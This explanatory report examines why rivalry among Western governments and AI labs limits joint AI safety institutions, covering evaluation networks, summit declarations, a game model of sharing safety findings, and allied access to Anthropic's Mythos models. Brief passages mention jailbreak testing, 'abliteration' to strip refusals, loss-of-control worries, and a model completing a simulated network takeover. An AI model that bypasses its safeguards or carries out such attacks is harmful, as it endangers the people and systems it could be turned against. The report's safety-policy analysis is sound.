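# Geopolitical and commercial rivalry as obstacles to joint AI safety institutions among Western states and labs

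## What a joint AI safety institution is and why rivals hold back

A joint AI safety institution is a standing body through which several states or companies share AI safety research, testing or incident information. AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because their developers lose control of them. Governments have said for some years that they should do part of this work together. Their 2023 declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain called many AI risks "inherently international in nature, and so … best addressed through international cooperation". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) opens with that line. Three years after Bletchley, Western governments and companies have many declarations and several national testing institutes,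 but they run very little together.

The rivals are mostly allied states and companies that often hire from one another. These ties probably make cooperation easier than it is between the United States and China. But the companies compete over nearly everything, and the states compete to lead in a strategic technology.

### The governments and the labs

Most of the leading Western labs are American. A lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through London-based Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. In the same prospectus,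 Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

The US government has mostly left safety to these companies. On 29 September 2026, all five and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump praised it as "tremendous self-policing", a fair description because each company is responsible for its own safety. The government's own testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

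Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, even though the United States has most of the models to be tested and Britain has few.

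The European Union has taken a third route, through law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers are strong, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Other allies, including Japan and Canada, have their own safety institutes.

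### Three forms of joint institution

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and then pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. By this definition, a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul is coordination, while a joint testing exercise by the British and American institutes is collaboration. A joint institution makes collaboration permanent, and its possible forms differ mainly in how much the members have to give up.

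A network that compares methods requires the least from its members. They describe how they test models, try to agree on good practice and perhaps run the same test side by side, but each keeps its own staff, secrets and models. The existing example is NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. The weakness of such a network is that members can agree on how to look for a danger without any of them having examined a particular model.

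A body that tests its members' models needs access to them. A lab has to let outsiders examine its system, preferably before it goes on sale (pre-release testing), and accept the consequences of what they find. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, notes that designing good evaluations may require the ability to copy a model, which endangers the lab's commercial position and could let the model spread before anyone has tested it properly. AISI and CAISI both test models nationally, and they have published a joint assessment of at least one, Kimi K3. But that model comes from a Chinese lab, so neither government had to expose one of its own companies to the other.

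The most demanding form is a laboratory with its own staff and computers. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Members would have to fund the laboratory every year and would lose some good researchers to it. The requirements Chatham House lists include data centres, secure funding, and privileged access to the companies' newest models and training data. The laboratory would need this access because a public safety laboratory would be unlikely to own the most capable systems itself. Even with its own money and staff, it would therefore depend on the companies for the models it studies.

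### Four obstacles

The first obstacle is **security and sovereignty**. The leading state worries that shared work will help others catch up. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the main risks of cooperation, along with the exposure of secrets that have little to do with AI. Their example is a study of how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, which partners can't do well without knowing where that infrastructure is weak. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of AISI, states that only governments can run tests bearing on national security because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The tests that matter most to a joint body's members are therefore the hardest to pool. States without leading labs worry that if their safety work depends on access to American models, the American government or an American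 company can end it.

Bucknall and colleagues wrote with the United States and China in mind, and some of the concerns they list apply poorly to allies. Britain, for example, is unlikely to fear that American engineers will plant a back door in shared test software. The fear of losing a lead applies to allies more readily.

Companies have a similar worry about **commercial secrets**. Safety researchers want to know what went into a model's training, how its safeguards work and where they fail, and competitors want some of the same information. A lab cannot always separate out the part that is safe to share. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that research ideas, datasets and code are hard to disentangle from product plans and technical infrastructure.

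Knowledge or tools are **dual use** when they help make AI systems safer but also help make them more capable or more dangerous. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It makes models behave better and also perform better. Dual use is a separate problem from secrecy because it remains even when partners trust each other completely. A finding that speeds everyone up equally may leave everyone worse off, even though it gives no one an advantage.

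The risk depends on what the partners share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared infrastructure and joint evaluations carry more risk than written protocols and research on verification, meaning ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know, while computers shared for safety experiments can also be used to train a more powerful model.

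The last obstacle is **lack of trust that others will reciprocate**. A lab or state may be willing to share if others do, but hold back because it expects them to free-ride, taking what it offers and giving nothing in return. This can happen without ill will on anyone's part, as a small numerical example shows.

### The sharing game

Suppose two competing labs, A and B, have each made a safety finding that the other lacks. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Receiving the other's finding cuts a lab's chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. An accident does 50 units of harm to the lab that has it. It also does 20 units of harm to the rival, because the public and regulators will blame the whole industry. The advantage lost by sharing a finding does 1 unit of harm to the sharer.

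If A shares and B does not, B's expected accident losses fall by 2 percent of 50, or 1.0. A also benefits, because an accident at B would have hurt it too, but only by 2 percent of 20, or 0.4. A loses an advantage worth 1, so its net loss is 0.6. If both share, each gains 1.0 from the other's sharing and loses 0.6 from its own, for a net gain of 0.4.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A +0.4, B +0.4 | A −0.6, B +1.0 |
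| **A withholds** | A +1.0, B −0.6 | A 0, B 0 |

If B shares, A gets 1.0 by withholding and 0.4 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −0.6 by sharing. A is better off by 0.6 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 0.4 if both had shared.

The underlying argument is older than any current frontier model. Askell and colleagues made it in 2019 about responsible development in general: a company that spends more time on safety risks falling behind one that does not, so all of them may spend less than they would like. They give a condition for when cooperation pays. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for one's own payoff from mutual cooperation, from cooperating alone, from defecting on a cooperator and from mutual defection. Cooperating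 is rational if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the numbers above, the left side is *p* − 0.6 and the right side is *p*, so the condition fails for every value of *p*. Askell and colleagues put trust first among five factors that favour cooperation (the others concern the four payoffs), but in this game A would do better by not sharing even if it were certain of B's good faith. Trust matters only when A can make its own sharing depend on B's.

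Simultaneous exchange is the simplest way to do that. If the two findings are exchanged at the same moment or not at all, the two lopsided outcomes disappear and the choice is between 0.4 and 0. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes an extreme version of this in an economic model of labs that race for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Three racing labs get through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own, because none could get ahead. The model is stylised and its idealised openness is far from how any leading lab behaves, but it does show how much of the problem comes from the prospect of a lead.

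A swap is risky because B may hand over something worthless. A then gets −0.6 instead of 0.4, so the exchange is worth entering only if A thinks the chance of a genuine finding is above 60 percent. Someone therefore has to be able to verify what each side offers, ideally without revealing it.

Labs also have more reason to share findings if they expect to keep doing so over many rounds. Suppose each lab will stop sharing for good once the other cheats, and that cheating brings an extra 0.6 today but forfeits 0.4 in every later round. Sharing is then the better policy if the chance of a further round is always at least 60 percent. If a cheat goes unnoticed for two rounds instead of one, the required chance rises to about 77 percent, so verification matters here too. Askell and colleagues suggest that partners open up step by step, so that neither side has much to gain from cheating at any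 one stage.

They also saw that this works less well if AI progress is very rapid, because development then resembles a game played only once and the players can't count on later rounds. Cooperation is also harder when firms are in unequal positions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. It examines a pattern of play in which the leader pauses at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, while a firm that is behind always races. This requires each firm to know how far along the other is, which labs do not normally tell each other.

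Sharing can also become the better choice if the rules of the game stay the same but the numbers change. It is better whatever the rival does if it costs less than 0.4, or if an accident at one lab hurts the other by more than 50. Security fears and commercial secrecy raise the cost of sharing. Dual use can turn the benefit into a loss, if a finding meant to prevent accidents also helps the rival build something more dangerous. Being first may not be worth a great deal, as Askell and colleagues concede, since companies that arrive later can often learn from the pioneer at little cost. To the extent that labs overestimate the value of being first, they also overestimate the cost of sharing.

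This cost-benefit reasoning fits the three forms of institution fairly well. Members of a network give up little by comparing methods, probably little enough to do it without any guarantee of return, which would explain why networks are the form that governments have managed to build. A testing body can provide the verification that members need before they exchange anything more valuable, provided that the labs give it access. In a joint laboratory, the findings belong to all the members from the start, so nobody has to share first. But the laboratory needs funding, and a government that expects its allies to pay anyway has the same reason to withhold its money as lab A has to withhold its finding.

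## The network of government AI safety institutes and the Paris declarations

Allied governments began signing joint statements on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the closest thing they have to a joint AI safety institution. The network has been called NAAIMES since December 2025 and still had the same ten members in July 2026.

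The United States led the network at first. Its Commerce and State Departments hosted the launch in San Francisco, and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was the first chair. The *FACT SHEET* on the launch from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, lists four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information among countries at different stages of development. The members wanted to avoid duplicating work. The American hosts also hoped to prevent a global patchwork of rules that might hamper innovation, so the network had a commercial purpose from the start.

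The members' mission statement accurately described the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". On the same day, the US government announced a separate body, the TRAINS Taskforce, to test AI models for national security risks such as help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks. Its members are all American, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency, and one of its aims is to maintain American leadership in AI. The US, as host, therefore kept the tests that governments care about most outside the network from the first day.

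### The funding pledge

At the launch, six funders pledged a total of more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI systems produce. The concerns were fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented.

| Funder | Pledge in US dollars |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | 3.8 million for one fiscal year |
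| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| CSIRO, Australia's science agency | 1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by labs and philanthropies | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 million for 2025 |

These sums total $11.27 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian funding. Governments account for about $7 million of that. None of the money went into a common fund. USAID intended its share for countries where it already worked, and South Korea channelled its share through its own institute's programme. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this was coordination, because the members agreed on a research agenda and each paid for its own part.

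Detecting fake images was also an easy subject to agree on, because funding research into it doesn't erode much of any lab's lead or reveal a weakness in any government's defences. Even so, the arrangement depended on each funder's domestic politics. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, which had made the largest pledge for the first year.

### The joint tests

The members had finished their first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to "closed-domain" hallucination, which means stating things that are not in the document it was given.

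The exercise mainly examined how the testers worked. NIST reported that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could affect the results. For example, if one institute lets a model work through a problem before answering and another asks only for the answer, they could get different scores from the same model on the same questions. Without an agreed procedure, a government reading a foreign institute's report cannot tell whether a model has improved or the testers have changed their settings. The need for such a procedure is a good reason to have a network, even one with very little power.

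But the choice of model and topics limits what the exercise can show about cooperation between rivals. Meta had already published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, so the institutes needed no privileged access and Meta gave up no secrets. The results also would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

The San Francisco exercise was a pilot for a broader one ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Singapore's institute led that second test, which covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models with public weights, to test whether the models would help with crimes or violate someone's privacy, and whether users could bypass their safeguards. An AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers. The safeguards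 worked better in some languages than in others. The AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers, so the participants recommended clearer instructions for both.

A third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks and paid more attention to problems in the testing than to the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were still immature. The network had by then moved closer to testing dangerous capabilities, but still mostly with public material.

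### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name without the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release on the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the new name as reflecting the network's evolving priorities. The change probably also had a diplomatic use, because the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety, as its vice-president had made clear in Paris that February, while measurement is hard to object to. The United States remained a member.

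AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego talks, indicates what the members can agree on. Most of it is ordinary good practice in experimental science. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, check the transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard may work in one and fail in another.

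Members of the network had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Some outside evaluators work this way, while others simply measure how well a model does on a public benchmark. Members also had not settled what evaluators should publish. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to do something dangerous lets other scientists check the finding, but it may also let other people reproduce the dangerous behavior. This dual-use problem arises even among governments that are on good terms.

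The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, on the margins of another machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance document. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its four subjects:

- how to define the aim of an evaluation and pick suitable benchmarks
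- how to keep evaluations comparable, both in the settings used to run the model and in the scoring
- how to improve capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can
- how to run the tests and keep track of results, including logs and common bugs

Elicitation matters because careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers who give a model poor instructions or no tools learn only what it does under those conditions, and a determined attacker will work harder to draw out its abilities.

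The document builds on an earlier American one, NIST AI 800-2, so American standards work still shapes what the network does, even though Britain now runs it. The members will next work on further guidance on agents.

Three members also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, with their tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. The French institute, INESIA, wrote about how to test when time, computing power and access are short. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with tests that need few resources and show whether to look closer. Most of the network's members face these shortages, as few have a budget close to AISI's.

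Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible, with an exception for "selective disclosure". They should state the purpose and method of a test, but withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber dangers, along with what they have learned about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. One reason is to prevent misuse. Another is to avoid contamination, since developers may train on published test questions, even by accident, and the test then stops working.

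This advice is sensible for a public document, but the exception covers nearly everything a government would most want to learn from an ally's tests. Members would need a confidential channel to exchange that information, and the network's published work consists of methods and general lessons.

Members share know-how, including tools such as the Engineering Playbook that AISI brought to Seoul, but they do not pool models or staff. A member that wants to examine an unreleased system has to arrange this with the developer or rely on its own law, as the EU can. Members also have no binding duties toward each other, so an institute that finds something alarming in a model does not have to tell the others.

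### The Paris declaration of February 2025

The governments' differences became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris, less than three months after the San Francisco launch. France and India, the co-hosts, asked the participants to sign a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. The American and British governments did not sign, but 60 countries did, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published includes China as well as Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Kenya, which are all members of the network.

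*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 29 signatories to the Bletchley declaration and 11 to the leaders' declaration at Seoul in 2024, most of them Western. The Paris statement had many more signatories than either, but unlike at the previous summits, the United States, which has most of the leading labs, and the United Kingdom, which has the best-funded public testing institute, did not sign.

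The text was not demanding. Its signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, and sustainable "for people and the planet". They also noted AI's use of energy, which no earlier summit had discussed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called a leaked draft vague and fluffy, with only a cursory allusion to the aims of Bletchley. It also relayed a *Times* report that the US had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations.

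Vice-President JD Vance explained the American view in a speech at the summit. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he said. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and said that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He mainly criticized the EU's Digital Services Act and privacy rules, which he said imposed unacceptable costs on smaller companies. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, he also said that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He said the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead.

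Vance objected in his speech on economic grounds, because rules made in Brussels fall mostly on American companies, and on ideological grounds. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* on the summit suggested that some people might read the call for inclusive AI under international frameworks as the kind of "ideological bias" that Vance rejected. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections was to testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the administration stayed in the network that does this testing.

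The United States refused to sign because it thought the declaration contained too much, whereas the British government thought it contained too little. The government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" about national security.

It is hard to know how far to believe the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The obvious suspicion was that Britain did not want to be seen siding with Europe against the new American administration, though Downing Street denied that the United States had played any part in the decision. President Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, and Britain was trying to stay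 on good terms with him while also moving closer to the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

Other evidence fits the official account. Three days after the summit the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Britain had also signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not refusing all cooperation with the French hosts. Both motives may well have influenced the decision. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal put Britain's "hard-won credibility" on AI safety at risk.

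### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 there were several overlapping efforts to get leaders to agree on AI. France hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, the leading French lab, to lunch with the heads of government. Ministers had just updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, but the leaders did not mention it in any of their texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

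On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed this Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France did not, although it was about to convene the UN Security Council on the same subject.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, testified to the Council on 23 September. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more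 powerful* (2026) reports that Altman also said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that competing countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology.

The heads of two fiercely competing companies rarely ask for common rules in the same room on the same day. The sharing game gives reason to expect such a request. The request also carries little risk for them when the government most able to grant it is known to be opposed.

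Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". Washington was thus offering its allies the use of American AI but no joint say over it. The value of this offer depends on what the American government lets foreigners use, and in 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

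The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, disagreed. He said the companies were right to warn that the world could not leave disaster prevention to them. He said Britain would make the control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global safety standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology. Such objections make it harder for Western governments to present a group of allies as a step towards global rules.

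Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first UN speech, in the same week, to announce both an AI defence partnership with the United States and a push for global AI rules that President Trump rejects. Britain can pursue both only as long as the United States treats disagreement over rules as separate from cooperation on defence.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

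President Macron tried again on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers joined him in Paris or by video, and many of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the full text, which has three commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The signatories single out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and risk assessments. They name NAAIMES as a network that can help make evaluation methods and results comparable across countries.

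On responsibility, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This risk mostly concerns models with public weights, because anyone who has the weights can alter them.

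The last commitment is to share information about incidents. The signatories see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in passing on timely warnings within and between industry and government. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This commitment is the closest the Call comes to a joint institution, but the wording is cautious. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

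It is not entirely clear who signed, because the official lists differ. The first, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

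However, Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French journalist's account, reported that the French presidency's list had twelve states on the same day, including Kenya but neither Britain nor Japan. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that Burnham offered AISI's expertise to the meeting but does not mention a signature. The Dutch list is the latest official one to give all the names, but it is weak evidence that Britain signed.

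The sources agree on who did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either, which leaves only two of the five leading American labs as signatories. Four of the ten members of NAAIMES are on the Dutch list.

### Does modest cooperation achieve anything?

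CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and the text supports this criticism because it sets no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc points out that the signatories also agreed on no shared level of risk at which a developer must stop. In that respect the Call is weaker than the commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024, when they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold, though each company chose its own. Google, Meta and xAI made that promise but later stayed away from Paris.

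The Call's pledge on outside testing is heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that already has evaluators it is comfortable with, such as the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, can meet this condition without changing anything. The promise to comply with national standards likewise matters only where such standards exist. It adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires standardised tests and incident reports from the providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, and it requires little in the United States, where the government leaves most of this to the companies.

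Technomedia suggests a good test of the Call's worth, which is to ask who could make a developer delay a launch if an independent evaluator found a serious danger beforehand. The Call gives that power to nobody who did not already have it.

There is still a reasonable case for this kind of cooperation. Enforcing a common limit would require a common way to measure whether a model has crossed it, and the joint tests showed how easily measurements diverge. Agreement on methods takes years and can proceed while governments disagree on other matters. The network survived the American and British refusals to sign in Paris, a change of administration in Washington and the loss of its original name. The United States would probably have left a body with real powers over American labs.

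Shared definitions could also make warnings more useful. If one company reports an event as a serious loss of control and another records the same thing as a software bug, an alert system's warnings will be unreliable. The Call's signatories want to agree on definitions before they decide whether to build anything. That may be the right order, but they have set no date for the decision.

This argument is weakest on access. Good methods reduce risk only when somebody applies them to a new model in time. The network cannot arrange that, though AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office can, each in its own way. Better guidance helps most other members interpret other people's test reports, which is useful but does not protect them if an ally or a company decides to stop publishing.

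### Agreements between two countries

Some governments have tried to make more progress by working in pairs. On 13 October 2026, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their AI security partnership, which dates from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards and regularly exchange information on frontier models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also improve how they share information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports where appropriate.

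The use of Five Eyes channels is the most important difference from NAAIMES. Canada's own institute advises evaluators to withhold dangerous details from the public, and the two governments can already share such details securely. Their intelligence services have exchanged secrets for decades and expect to continue, so the governments have some trust to build on. NAAIMES has no equivalent channel, because its ten members include countries outside the alliance.

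Britain and Canada are still cautious about joint work. More than two years after becoming partners, they have agreed to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. However well they work together, they mostly study models that foreign companies control. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American owner.

The United States is therefore the more valuable partner for Britain. In April 2024 the two governments signed an agreement for their institutes to develop tests together, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. The institutes went further late that year, jointly testing new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. NAAIMES has not matched this collaboration on the products of leading American companies. It was possible because both labs agreed and the American government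 was willing to let a foreign institute work beside its own.

The two institutes kept working together after the change of administration, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and it is unclear whether Washington would again let British testers examine an unreleased American one. CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent leader also make it a weaker partner than it was meant to be. If the defence partnership that Burnham announced in September goes ahead, the most sensitive joint work may move there, where the other eight members of the network could not take part.

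## Allied access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In 2026 allied governments found that they could not count on access to Anthropic's new Mythos models, even for testing. These American models are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

### The restricted release in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April 2026. It did not put the model on general sale because it expected attackers to use it. It set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations restricted access so that they can secure their own software. The model is dual-use because the search that helps a company repair a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies (including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) and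 another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

AISI had access from the start and published its results within a week. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

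The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so 3 in 10 may be too low. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10.

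The rest of Europe had no such results of its own. According to The Decoder, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency learned something about how the model worked from those talks but did not get to test it.

The Decoder attributes this to the EU's lack of a body that could deal with a lab on equal technical terms. It does not blame European regulation, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. AISI had £100 million in public money and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and months of paperwork made it hard to hire the right people. This explains well enough why Anthropic wanted AISI as a tester, but less well why European banks and power companies could not use the model to look for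 vulnerabilities in their own systems, as American companies were doing. That use did not require an evaluation team.

In early May Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. The AI Office had also held talks with Anthropic without getting access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). That same month George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering it a model with similar abilities. AISI had by then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on cyber tasks (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic Denies EU Access to Claude Mythos, ChatGPT 5.5 Comes to Rescue*). Competition between the labs thus brought the EU an offer of access to a comparable model after talks with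 Anthropic had failed to secure access to Mythos.

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Only Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. AISI was among the outside bodies that had spent the previous weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards.

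Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from access to either model, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order was an export control, a government restriction on giving foreigners access to a technology, and it made no exception for allies. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law treats showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

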